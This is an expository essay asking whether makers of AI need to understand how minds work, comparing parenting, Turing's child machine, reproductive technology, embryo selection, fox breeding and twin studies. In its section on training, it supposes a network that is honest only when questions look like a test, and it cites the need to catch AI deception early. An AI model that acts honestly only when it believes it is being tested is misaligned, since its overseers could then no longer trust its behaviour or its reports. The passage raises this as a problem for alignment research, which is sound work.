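# Must the maker of a mind understand how it works? Parenting, education and engineering compared

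## The argument from parenting and its terms

Parents and teachers raise infants into functioning adults, yet almost none of them could describe what happens inside a mind as it develops. Some people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) infer that if people can raise good minds without a theory of how minds work, engineers can too. This is the argument from parenting. It bears mostly on AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems aims that fit human ones. Many alignment researchers start from the opposite assumption, that nobody should trust an artificial mind without some way of reading its inner workings. They call this kind of reading interpretability.

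Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Parents and teachers regularly produce competent and decent adults.
2. Parents and teachers have no detailed theory of how minds work.
3. Their success comes from what they do, and not from a design that something else supplied.
4. The maker of an artificial mind is in the same position as a parent or teacher in the respects that matter.
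5. So the maker of an artificial mind needs no detailed theory of how minds work.

Premise 3 is easy to overlook. Someone who knows no botany can grow an oak by planting an acorn, but nobody concludes that such a person could build an oak. If children turn out well mainly because of the machinery they inherit, then parents' ignorance is like the planter's. The conclusion is fairly modest, since a theory of minds could still be useful even if makers can manage without one.

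### Turing's child machine

The comparison goes back to Alan Turing, the British mathematician and a founder of computer science. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether a computer answering typed questions can pass for a person, a test he called the imitation game. He doubted that a program good enough to pass would need more than about a billion binary digits. He estimated that sixty programmers, working at his own rate of a thousand digits a day, could write it in fifty years if they discarded nothing, and he wanted a quicker method.

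Turing proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it, which he thought would be quicker than programming an adult's. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its initial state, its education and its other experience, so a programmer who could supply the initial state might leave the rest to teaching. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He presented this as a hope, and the saving in labour depends on it, because only a small mechanism is easy to program. The usual objection is that children are not blank slates. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026), though sympathetic, grants in a footnote that nature gives them much of their structure. Turing did not expect the first child machine to be any good. The experimenter would teach one, see how well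 it learned, and try another, using their own judgment in place of natural selection.

Two passages in the paper come close to the argument from parenting. Near the end, Turing remarks that a learning machine's teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent, whereas in ordinary computing the operator wants a clear picture of the machine's state at every step. Much earlier, when deciding what to count as a machine, Turing wants to include one that works even though its constructors cannot satisfactorily describe how, because their method was "largely experimental". He also wants to exclude people "born in the usual manner". This earlier passage is about the definition of a machine rather than child machines, and it shows only that he thought a machine of this kind was possible.

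Turing never drew the conclusion in line 5, and parts of his text count against it. He expected the teacher's ignorance to apply "most strongly" to the later education of a machine of well-tried design, after somebody had got the child machine right. He also thought that an experimenter who could trace the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to cure it, which was one reason he hoped to work faster than evolution. Turing's scheme therefore involves two jobs, designing the child machine and teaching it, and understanding helps with the design. An AI developer does both jobs, while parents only teach.

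### Later versions

Croeser and Eckersley (2019), in *Theories of Parenting and Their Application to Artificial Intelligence*, urged AI researchers to see themselves as parents, since both create new agents that often act in ways nobody intended. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, observes that people have always faced an alignment problem with their children, and that caregivers "somehow accomplish the task". The philosopher Amanda Askell leads the team at Anthropic that shapes the character of its AI model, Claude. Mint's *This philosopher is teaching AI to have morals* reports that she compares her work to raising a child. In W Magazine's October 2026 interview *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, she says that developers should at least teach models to be good in the way people teach other people.

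The most explicit statement of the argument is *Why Human Alignment Works Without Interpretability* (pranmod01, 2025), an essay on a personal site. It observes that people cannot inspect one another's motives, and often not their own, yet they keep each other in line through praise, blame, exclusion, apology and repair. It concludes that responding to correction matters more than being transparent. The essay also says that social correction works because no single person can overpower everyone else and because most people's responses to feedback are genuine. A very capable AI system might satisfy neither condition, so its developers would need enough interpretability to catch deception early. The essay therefore gives up premise 4 for the most powerful systems and stops short of line 5.

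Some claims that sound like the argument from parenting are really about moral theory. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) points out that children may become decent without anyone telling them the rules they live by, and suggests that AI models could absorb values from well-chosen text in the same way. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing the AI researcher Richard Sutton in 2025, similarly said that parents teach honesty and integrity without having settled what true morality is. Anthropic's published statement of how it wants Claude to behave expresses the hope that Claude, like people, can be ethical without first resolving the hard questions of ethics (quoted in thezvi, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). Even if all of this is right, line 5 could still be false, because a developer who doesn't need a definition of goodness may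 still need some way to find out whether training has produced any.

### What it can mean to understand a mind

Whether premise 2 is true depends on what "a theory of how minds work" means. For example, a frightened four-year-old refuses to go into her bedroom. Her father works out that she has mistaken the coat on the door for a man, and he moves it. He has used everyday mindreading, the ability to tell what someone believes, wants or feels.

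People acquire this ability very early. *Finding our inner scientist* (Gopnik, 2004) describes an experimenter who acted disgusted by crackers and delighted by raw broccoli, then asked babies to give her some food. Fourteen-month-olds gave her the crackers, which they liked themselves, but eighteen-month-olds gave her the broccoli. By age four, children who find pencils in a candy box understand that someone else who sees the closed box will expect candy. Parents therefore had this skill long before they had children, and they didn't learn it from a science of mind.

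Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to attribute mental states, such as purposes, to others. The phrase comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who showed a chimpanzee named Sarah films of a man facing a problem, such as bananas out of reach, and then let her choose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, which they took as evidence that she attributed a purpose to the man. They used the word "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly and because attributing them yields predictions. Having a theory of mind in this sense does not require knowledge of brains or mechanisms. It is therefore false in this sense that parents have no theory of mind, and premise 2 must mean something else.

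The father may also know that sitting with his daughter calms her, and that it works badly when he is upset himself. He then knows which treatment usually leads to which result, but not why. Graf, Zanca and colleagues (2022), in *Neurobiology of Parental Regulation of the Infant and Its Disruption by Trauma*, review the evidence for these regularities. Children in threatening places show less fear when a parent is there, a parent soothes a crying child better than a stranger who does much the same things, and an agitated parent can make the fear worse. Someone who knows only the regularity will discover where it stops holding only when it fails. For example, *Maternal Buffering of Human Amygdala-Prefrontal Circuitry During Childhood but Not During Adolescence* reports that cues from the mother reduced activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, in children but not in adolescents.

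A mechanistic theory is an account of a mind's inner parts and processes, detailed enough to predict what it will do in new conditions. Neuroscientists have part of such a theory for fear in infant rats. According to Graf and colleagues, the mother's smell reaches the pup's hypothalamus and suppresses the release of corticosterone, a stress hormone that the pup's amygdala needs for fear learning. Knowing this mechanism makes possible an intervention that good mothering would not suggest. When researchers blocked the hormone with a drug, pups that had suffered rough maternal care stopped behaving abnormally towards their mothers in a stressful test. The evidence for the same mechanism in children is mostly correlational, because researchers cannot do such experiments on them. Even specialists therefore lack a mechanistic theory of one child's fear of the dark, let alone of the whole child,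 so premise 2 holds if it is about mechanistic theory.

The conclusion must then also be about mechanistic theory. It does not show that a developer can do without everyday mindreading or knowledge of regularities, which parents have in abundance. Gopnik lists theory of mind among the abilities that make human care work. How far mindreading carries over to something that isn't human is unclear. Askell told W Magazine that she does some "model psychologizing" with Claude. When Claude seems hesitant, she asks whether her wording sounded slightly harmful to the model, whereas she might suspect a hesitant person of taking criticism badly. She also looks for the source in its training rather than in a childhood. This is still mindreading, but it relies on different assumptions, and its accuracy needs checking case by case.

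### Competence and good character

Premise 1 treats two achievements, competence and good character, as one. Competence is being able to do things well, whatever one's aims. Good character is having aims and restraints that others have reason to welcome, and keeping them even when unobserved or powerful. A skilled forger has competence without good character. The standard AI example, which Gopnik retells from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a machine that has the sole goal of making paperclips and is so good at it that it ends up using people as raw material.

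Turing's paper is about competence. The imitation game tests whether a machine's answers can pass for a person's, and he hoped that machines would one day compete with people in all purely intellectual fields. He did not discuss what such a machine would want, or how it would behave once it was more capable than its teacher.

The argument hardly needs the example of parents any more to show that people can make something competent without understanding how it works. Aydin and colleagues describe language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as starting to overtake people at many tasks, and developers built these models without a mechanistic theory of them. This is more direct evidence than anything about children.

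The comparison with parents is still relevant to good character, but the evidence is harder to interpret. pranmod01 brings up sociopaths, who seem to respond to social norms while exploiting them. In his conversation with Sutton, Patel said parents hope to give their children values robust enough that they will act reasonably if they ever hold power. Most children never hold much, so parenting provides many examples of ordinary decency among rough equals but few of people in power, which is the situation that worries people about AI.

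### Training and internals

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A network is a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus a fixed recipe for combining them with an input through multiplication, addition and a few other simple operations. The weights start out random, and so does the output. Training automatically adjusts the weights until the outputs score well on a chosen measure. For a language model, it begins with pre-training, in which the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, the error is *L* = −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is near 1. The computer uses calculus to find which way a small change in each weight *w* would reduce the error, then replaces *w* with *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* is a small step size. It repeats this over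 an enormous body of text. Post-training makes further adjustments of the same kind to turn the text predictor into a conversation partner and reinforce the behaviour its developers want. People choose the text, the measure and the recipe, but the weights are set by this automatic process.

The developer of a trained network can inspect all its internals, both the weights and the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. But a weight of 0.0213 means only that the network multiplies one intermediate value by 0.0213 before adding the result to some others. No programmer chose that number for a reason, and the same weight may play a part in answers about cookery and about tax law. By contrast, the author of a line in a hand-written program had a purpose for it and can usually state it. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) compares the position of network developers to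 that of Turing's teacher, because they can guide a network's development from outside while its internal representations remain "only partially understood". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* accordingly warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the ideals set out in the document.

In the same interview, Sutton sharply distinguished children, whom people make without understanding intelligence, from designed minds, whose workings their makers will understand. Trained networks don't fit neatly into either category, since engineers design the procedure that produces the mind. Turing had described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and he thought there were probably a great many solutions. Training ends at one of them, and the score doesn't show which. An honest network and one that is honest only when the questions look like a test could earn the same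 score. They would differ in generalisation, meaning how behaviour learned in some situations carries over to others.

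## Reproduction and reproductive technology: making without understanding

A couple who conceive a child have in one sense made a mind, and they did not need to understand how minds work to do it. How much this supports the argument from parenting depends on what counts as making and on where the mind's design came from.

### What a maker has to know

The philosopher Fred Dretske (1994) titled a paper *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*. This is equivalent to "if you know how it works, you can make one", so it treats the ability to make a thing as a condition for understanding it. It leaves open whether a maker has to understand the thing, and so doesn't support people who want AI developers to understand their systems, although it may look as if it does.

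Dretske himself recounts that his son once built a television from a kit by following the manual, knowing almost nothing about electricity, and learned nothing about how televisions work. Making something is therefore not enough for understanding it. Dretske also softens the claim that making is necessary, since someone may understand a device but lack the money, materials or strength to build it. He requires only that they know how one is put together.

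The knowledge Dretske has in mind is a recipe for assembling the thing from parts one already understands. *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of lecture notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, quotes his essay at length and includes his requirement that no ingredient already have the capacity the recipe is meant to produce. As a boy, Dretske tried to make fudge by melting fudge and only ruined the pan. A recipe for thought can't include anybody's thinking, just as a recipe for cake can't include a cake.

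Parents have no such recipe. An egg and a sperm cannot think, so conception doesn't quite make a mind out of things that already have minds. But parents don't understand the parts, and they don't assemble them either, because the embryo's cells divide and specialise without instructions from anyone. Parents rely on this inherited machinery much as the boy who built a television from a kit relied on the engineers who designed it.

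Turing ran into the same difficulty when he had to say which machines could play the imitation game. He wanted to allow every engineering technique, admit machines that their constructors couldn't explain, and exclude people born in the usual way, but it was hard to meet all three conditions at once. To exclude ordinary births, he considered requiring the engineers to be all of one sex, but he thought it was probably possible to rear a complete person from a single skin cell. He wrote that this would deserve "the very highest praise", but he didn't think people would call it constructing a thinking machine. He therefore stopped trying to allow every technique and admitted only digital computers.

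Turing doesn't explain why growing a person from a skin cell wouldn't count as constructing a thinking machine. The biologist's ignorance can't be the reason, because Turing had just allowed for constructors who can't explain how their machine works. A more likely reason is that the cell already holds what it takes to grow a person, and the biologist merely gets it started. If so, Turing's doubt about this case is the same one that premise 3 raises about parents.

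### Ignorance as the artificer

Unlike the television kit, the human body had no designer who understood it, if Darwin was right. The critic R. B. MacKenzie thought this absurd. In 1868 he complained that Darwin had replaced a wise creator with "Absolute Ignorance", and he summed up the theory as the principle that a maker can build a flawless machine without knowing how. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), accepts this summary as fair and says that Darwin was right.

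Natural selection needs only organisms that vary, offspring that resemble their parents, and some variants that leave more offspring than others. It accumulates good designs that nobody foresaw. Dennett compares the food sieve of the caddis larva, an aquatic insect, with a lobster trap. Both catch food in moving water, and there are good reasons for the features of both. Makers of lobster traps can mostly state their reasons, and one set of these appears in a patent application. The reasons for the sieve's features were not represented anywhere, including in the insect's brain, until biologists worked them out.

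Dennett pairs this with an idea of Turing's. Before electronic computers, "computers" were people who calculated for a living, many with degrees in mathematics. Turing showed that a machine could do the same work without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett calls this competence without comprehension, though he adds that denying all comprehension becomes less convincing as the competence grows. Turing's idea concerns what the machine understands, whereas MacKenzie was complaining about what the maker understands. The argument from parenting requires only a maker who lacks understanding.

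Dennett's reply to MacKenzie shows that a process with no understanding can produce minds. It gives weaker support to a human who wants to make a mind without understanding it. Evolution took billions of years, and nobody had to answer for its failures. It also doesn't aim at good character. The cuckoo chick, Dennett's own example, succeeds by the standard of natural selection because it pushes its host's eggs out of the nest and so gets all the food, though it doesn't understand why this works.

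### From conception to cloning

Reproductive medicine helps show how much a maker needs to know, because each technique takes over a little more of what happens in ordinary conception. A couple conceiving naturally need to know almost nothing. In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which produced its first baby in 1978, clinicians use hormones to ripen several eggs at once, collect them, mix them with sperm in a dish, and place an embryo in the womb some days later. The clinicians have to know which doses, temperatures and culture fluids keep eggs and embryos alive, and they commonly rank embryos by how they look under a microscope. This knowledge consists of regularities in how cells behave and does not concern minds.

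Intracytoplasmic sperm injection (ICSI) helps men whose sperm are too few or too weak to fertilise an egg. An embryologist picks one sperm and injects it straight into the egg. Gianpiero Palermo and colleagues in Brussels reported the first pregnancies in 1992. Researchers took another ten years to identify PLC-zeta, the sperm protein usually credited with starting the egg's development, so clinics were making children by this method without knowing how its central step worked. But some men are infertile because part of their Y chromosome is missing, and ICSI lets them pass the defect on to their sons. A clinician needs to know some genetics to warn them of this.

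Cloning by nuclear transfer comes close to Turing's person reared from a skin cell. In the experiment that produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, Ian Wilmut and colleagues in Scotland took the nucleus of an udder cell from an adult sheep, put it into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed, and fused the two with an electric pulse. They made 277 such eggs and got one lamb. They had found that starving the donor cells to stop them dividing helped, but they couldn't explain in any detail how an egg resets an adult nucleus to an embryonic state.

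Nobody has credibly reported cloning a human, but if it were possible, the cloner would not need to know which genes matter. *Embryo selection*, an online essay on methods of genetic enhancement, makes this point and estimates that cloning the most exceptional donors could produce children three to four standard deviations above average in the chosen trait. (A standard deviation measures the spread in a population, and for IQ it is 15 points.) That is far more than anyone can gain by choosing among embryos with a genetic score, even though constructing the score takes a great deal of science. Cloning would do better, even without knowledge of the genes, because it copies a complete genome that has already produced an exceptional person.

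### Choosing embryos by score

Embryo testing began in the early 1990s with conditions that have a single genetic cause, such as cystic fibrosis. Most traits are polygenic, meaning that thousands of genetic variants each make a tiny difference. To predict one, researchers compare the genomes of hundreds of thousands of people and estimate *b*ⱼ, how much the trait differs on average with each extra copy of variant *j*. A person with *x*ⱼ copies of each variant has the polygenic score *S* = Σ *b*ⱼ*x*ⱼ. The score relies almost entirely on knowledge of regularities, because nobody has to know what any of the variants does in the body.

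A couple with several IVF embryos can have each one scored and implant the highest. How much they gain depends on how well the score predicts and how much the embryos differ. Let *R*² be the share of the trait's variance in the population that the score predicts. Measured in standard deviations of the trait, the scores of unrelated people then have variance *R*². Embryos from the same couple differ less. Half of the variance lies between families, in the average of the two parents' scores, and all the embryos have that half in common. The other half comes from the random shuffling of the parents' genes, so scores within a family have variance *R*²/2 and standard deviation √(*R*²/2). The expected gain over an average embryo, in standard deviations of the trait, is therefore about

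gain ≈ E[max of *n* standard normals] × √(*R*²/2),

where the first factor is how far the largest of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, on average. For five embryos it is 1.163. With *R*² = 0.05, the gain is 1.163 × 0.158 = 0.18 standard deviations, or about 2.8 IQ points.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used this kind of model and checked it on simulated embryos, which they generated by recombining the genomes of real adults. Their IQ score predicted 4.3% of the variance, and they estimated a gain of about 2.5 points from five embryos. Better scores have since raised the expected gain. In September 2026 the American company Nucleus Genomics released a set of scores called Vitruvian. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company says its intelligence score accounts for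 about 19% of the variance between siblings. The formula gives these gains in IQ points:

| Share of variance predicted | 2 embryos | 5 embryos | 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 19% | 2.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 |

The 14 IQ points the company advertised are the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos, according to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026). The worst embryo lies as far below the average as the best lies above it, so parents who would otherwise have implanted an embryo at random can expect to gain only half that, about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five.

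Choosing among more embryos doesn't help much. Karavani and colleagues calculated that choosing among a thousand would give only about 1.7 times the gain of choosing among ten. The score's accuracy matters more, but the gain grows only with the square root of the variance the score predicts, so doubling the gain requires a score that predicts four times as much variance.

These are averages, and a single child may differ widely from them. Karavani and colleagues also looked at 28 large families, with almost ten adult children each on average, and asked what would have happened if the parents had selected by a height score. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only 7 families and was shorter than the family's average in 5. For IQ, they worked through an optimistic case in which the score predicted 15% of the variance and, together with the parents' own IQs, captured the whole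 genetic contribution. The highest-scoring of ten embryos from average parents would then have an expected IQ of about 106, with a 95% range of 88 to 125 and about a one in four chance of an IQ below 100.

### Why the real gains are smaller

A score that predicts well among strangers can predict much less well among siblings. Parents provide both genes and a home, and the two are correlated. If variants that are common among well-off families happen to go with longer schooling, the score will attribute the effect of money to those variants. Embryos of the same couple would grow up in the same home, so this part of the prediction is useless for choosing between them. According to Emily Merchant in a UC Davis magazine article, the latest score for years of education accounts for about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. Using the sibling figure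 in the formula shrinks the gain by about 42%. For this reason, Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a 2025 survey of the industry, treats tests on pairs of siblings as essential for any company selling such scores. Nucleus did test Vitruvian on about 40,000 siblings, so its 19% already allows for this problem.

Ancestry is harder to deal with. The same education score accounts for almost none of the variance among people of colour, mainly because researchers built these scores largely on people of European descent. Many of the variants in a score have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited with a nearby variant that does. In a population with a different history, the two may no longer be inherited together, so the first stops being a reliable sign of the second. Someone who knew which variants had which effects could predict where the score would stop working,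 but anyone without that knowledge has to test it again in each population. Nucleus's sibling test used people of European ancestry in Britain.

Practical limits also reduce the gain. Karavani and colleagues say a typical IVF cycle yields three to eight viable embryos, and the top-scoring one may fail to implant. At age 40, about 60% of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes. People also tend to choose partners like themselves, which leaves less variation among their embryos. If parents select for *T* unrelated traits and weight them equally, the gain in each falls by a factor of √*T*, so with four traits the 2.8-point gain becomes 1.4.

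The prospects are better for avoiding disease. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, estimated that choosing the lowest-risk embryo of five could cut the risk of schizophrenia by about half. They explain the contrast with an example about IQ. About a third of people with an IQ below 70 are between 67.5 and 70, so adding 2.5 points would lift that third over the line even though each person had changed very little. Most people with a disease like schizophrenia are likewise only just past the threshold. The absolute benefit may still be small, since the risk of schizophrenia would drop from about 1% to 0.5%. The model also assumes that the polygenic score works as well within families as its developers report.

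### Companies, doctors and regulators

Couples can already buy these scores. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Orchid Health sells scores only for health risks, while Herasight adds height, body mass, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus also offers eye colour, baldness, acne and left-handedness. These traits concern health, appearance and competence, not honesty or kindness, so even much better scores for them would leave good character to what happens after birth.

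The companies defend embryo testing mainly as a matter of choice. Nucleus's founder, Kian Sadeghi, told CBS News that what counts as the best baby is "different for different parents". In CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, a customer who had paid about $10,000 called the test another tool for making an informed decision. Soufi's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports that Jonathan Anomaly, defending Herasight, argues that people already influence their children's genes when they choose a partner. That is true, but choosing a partner doesn't mean relying on a company's claim about how accurately it can rank embryos.

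Doctors' organisations mostly reject that claim, at least for now. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not offer polygenic screening outside supervised research. ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) says that selecting for traits such as intelligence falls outside reproductive medicine. Its European counterpart, ESHRE, accepts that scores can identify groups at risk but considers predictions for individuals highly unreliable. Some clinics offer the tests anyway. A fertility specialist in Beverly Hills told CBS News that most patients who hear about the option want it.

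Laws on embryo testing differ by country. In 2019, when Karavani and colleagues reviewed them, much of Europe allowed testing only for a high risk of serious disease, and Israel and China did not permit selection for traits. The United States had no rules against it. American oversight has since come partly from the advertising industry's own watchdog, the National Advertising Division, which recommended in September 2026 that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal, and Freedom Bunker had found no ruling by early November.

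Critics disagree about how much is possible. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that using even the best possible score of the current type to choose among ten embryos would gain about 6 IQ points, slightly less than Nucleus already claims. Part of the difference may arise because Nucleus corrects for the unreliability of the test it used, which raises its figure. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* objects more broadly that intelligence has no definitive genetic markers, only hundreds of very slight associations. That describes a polygenic score well, but it doesn't show that the score fails, because many slight associations can add up to a useful prediction. Sibling tests are needed to determine whether they do.

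### What selection can bring along

A breeder or clinic that selects on a score also gets the other effects of the chosen genes, because one gene can affect several traits (pleiotropy). Variants associated with a higher IQ are also associated, on average, with a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders but a higher risk of autism and anorexia. Karavani and colleagues therefore warn that choosing embryos for IQ would raise those two risks. They point to farming, where selection for growth and yield has caused serious health problems in dairy cattle and broiler chickens.

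The harm may be small. Lencz and colleagues simulated selecting embryos against one disease whose genetic risk was negatively correlated with that of a second. With a typical correlation of −0.1 and five embryos, the risk of the second disease rose by about 6% in relative terms when each disease affected 5% of people or fewer. With a correlation of −0.3, the strongest they found on record between two diseases, it rose by up to 22%. This calculation requires only a second score and the correlation between the two, not a theory of mechanism. But it covers only diseases that somebody has thought to score, and knowing what a gene does can suggest others to check.

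The best-known experiment in selecting for behaviour began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to breed tame foxes. Lyudmila Trut, who worked with him and later took over, described the method in *American Scientist* in 1999. The researchers started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. Every month, starting when a pup was one month old, an experimenter tested it by offering it food and trying to stroke it. The researchers bred only from the tamest, usually no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. They didn't train the foxes, and they kept human contact short so that any change would come from breeding.

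By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups were in what the team called the domesticated elite. These pups whimpered for attention and licked people's hands as dogs do. By the twentieth generation the share was 35%, and by 1999, after some 45,000 foxes, it was 70 to 80%. Belyaev and Trut produced a lasting disposition that people welcome by using a behavioural test and a rule about which animals to breed, with no account of the fox's brain to guide them. This is more useful evidence for the argument from parenting than embryo scores are, because tameness is closer to character than to competence.

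Levels of stress hormones also fell, to about half those of unselected foxes within 12 generations, which may be part of what tameness is. About 12% of the tame foxes had a white star on the forehead, compared with 0.7% of ordinary farm foxes, and 9% had curled tails, compared with 0.8%. Floppy ears, which popular accounts often mention, stayed rare. Belyaev thought that selecting for tameness had itself produced these changes, which resemble the differences between dogs and wolves. In 2014 Adam Wilkins, Richard Wrangham and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that this happened because selection had weakened the neural crest, a group of cells in the embryo that gives rise to pigment cells, parts of the skull and the glands that release adrenaline.

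Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged the story in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, published online in 2019. They traced Belyaev's foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. Photographs and records showed that some foxes there had white patches and behaved in a friendly way decades before the experiment. Some of the supposed side effects could therefore have already been present in the founding foxes and become more common by chance in a small population. Lord and colleagues also found little evidence that domestic animals share one set of these traits. Trut and colleagues replied in 2020 that the Canadian foxes were very different from Belyaev's.

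Selection clearly made the Siberian line much tamer, and the challenge doesn't change that result. The dispute is over which of the other changes selection caused. Sixty years of successful breeding hadn't settled that question, and a breeder who works only from behaviour has no easy way to answer it.

### Editing and the need for causes

Selection, whether of foxes or embryos, can only choose among genetic combinations that ordinary reproduction has produced. Gene editing can make other changes, but this requires knowing more than which variants correlate with a trait. Suppose a variant counted in a genetic score for IQ does not affect IQ itself but is usually inherited with a nearby variant that does. A clinic can still use it to choose embryos, because an embryo with the first variant probably has the second too. Editing the first variant alone, however, would not affect IQ. Editors need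 to know which variants cause the trait, and if they make a change that no living person has, they also need some account of what the gene does, because they cannot observe the effects of that change in existing people.

Karavani and colleagues mention the first births from edited human embryos, in China in 2018. The scientist responsible, He Jiankui, wanted to protect the children from HIV by disabling CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of the virus use to enter cells. He had better grounds than a polygenic score could give him, since people born with a particular deletion in this gene resist infection. But the editing made different changes at the same site, which nobody had studied in a living person, so decades of experience with natural carriers couldn't show what would happen to the children.

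## What parents shape and what they know

Hardly any parents edit their children's genes, and few select embryos. Most of their choices come after the birth, when they decide what the baby eats, who looks after it and, later, how to discipline it. Premise 1 of the argument from parenting is that children usually grow into competent and decent adults. This is broadly true, but there are more exceptions than the premise suggests. About a third of men born in England and Wales in 1953 had a criminal conviction by the age of 46, excluding most motoring offences. Premise 3, that children turn out this way because of what their parents do, is harder to check, since a child who turns out well might have done so with almost any parents.

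### Why children differ

Psychologists have mostly approached the problem by asking why people differ from one another. Their usual measure is heritability, the share of a trait's variation that comes from genes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, heritability concerns variation between individuals in a population, so it does not measure how far genes built the trait in a particular person. Humans have two legs because of their genes, yet the heritability of having two legs is low, because most people with fewer lost a leg through accident or disease.

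Researchers estimate heritability by comparing two kinds of twins. Identical (monozygotic, MZ) twins have the same genes, while fraternal (dizygotic, DZ) twins are no more alike genetically than other siblings. The researchers measure a trait in many pairs and calculate the correlation between twins, *r*MZ for the identical pairs and *r*DZ for the fraternal ones. They then assume that variation has three sources: genes, with a share *h*²; surroundings that make children in the same home alike, with a share *c*²; and everything else, including errors of measurement. Identical twins have the first two in common, so *r*MZ = *h*² + *c*². Fraternal twins have on average only half of the genetic part in common, so *r*DZ = *h*²/2 + *c*². Solving these two equations gives the formulas named after the geneticist Douglas Falconer:

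*h*² = 2(*r*MZ − *r*DZ) and *c*² = 2*r*DZ − *r*MZ.

If identical twins correlate at 0.60 and fraternal twins at 0.35, then *h*² is 2 × 0.25 = 0.50 and *c*² is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. The remaining 0.40 comes from whatever makes identical twins raised in the same home differ.

*Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) pooled virtually all the twin studies published between 1958 and 2012, which covered 17,804 traits. The table gives its average correlations for all traits and for four groups of traits. The last two columns are calculated with Falconer's formulas.

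| Trait | *r*MZ | *r*DZ | *h*² | *c*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traits | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Temperament and personality | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.48 | −0.01 |
| Higher-level cognition | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Conduct disorder | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Social values | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

On these figures, growing up in the same home doesn't make siblings any more alike in personality than their genes would. The home seems to have a greater effect on some traits more closely related to good character, including social values and conduct disorder, a diagnosis for children who persistently bully, steal or break serious rules. The estimate for social values is imprecise and based on few studies.

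The original studies reported a higher average *c*² of 0.17 and a lower *h*² of 0.49. Polderman and colleagues attribute the difference to how researchers choose models. When Falconer's formula gives a negative *c*², which makes no sense as a share of variation, researchers usually switch to a model without a shared environment. Their *c*² then counts as zero, so negative results no longer offset positive ones in the average.

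Both sets of figures depend on assumptions. If parents treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, in ways that affect the trait, the formulas count the extra resemblance as genetic. The meta-analysis *Heritability of personality* put heritability at 0.47 in twin studies but 0.22 in studies of families and adoptees. Part of that gap may be genetic, because identical twins share whole combinations of genes that parents and children, or ordinary siblings, do not. *c*² isn't a measure of parenting, because it includes the school and neighbourhood that siblings share and leaves out anything a parent does that affects two siblings differently.

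### Harris and her critics

The American writer Judith Rich Harris spent years writing in textbooks that parents have a powerful influence on their children, before she examined the evidence and stopped believing it. In *The Nurture Assumption* (1998) she argued that, apart from passing on genes, parents have little lasting effect on how their children behave outside the home, and that peers have much more. Lehrer's *Do Parents Matter?* (2009), an interview with Harris, shows that she still thought parents had some influence. She thought children learn how to behave in each setting, including the home, from their experience there. In Edge, an online magazine, she gave the example of accents. By nursery-school age, children start to replace the accent of their home with that of their peers, even though they still spend more time with their parents.

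Harris also saw historical evidence against the belief in parental power. She told Lehrer that American parents hit their children less and praised them more than they had during her childhood in the 1940s, yet the resulting adults were no less aggressive and no happier. This is weak evidence, since much else changed over those seventy years.

Adoption studies give her better support, because adoptive parents provide a home but not genes. In 1984 Sarnoff Mednick and colleagues published a study of criminal convictions among more than 14,000 Danish adoptees. Among the men whose biological and adoptive parents all had clean records, 13.5% had a conviction. The figure was 14.7% when only an adoptive parent had a conviction and 20.0% when only a biological parent did. A convicted adoptive parent made little difference on its own, while a convicted biological parent made a moderate difference.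 Even when both sets of parents had convictions, three-quarters of the sons had none.

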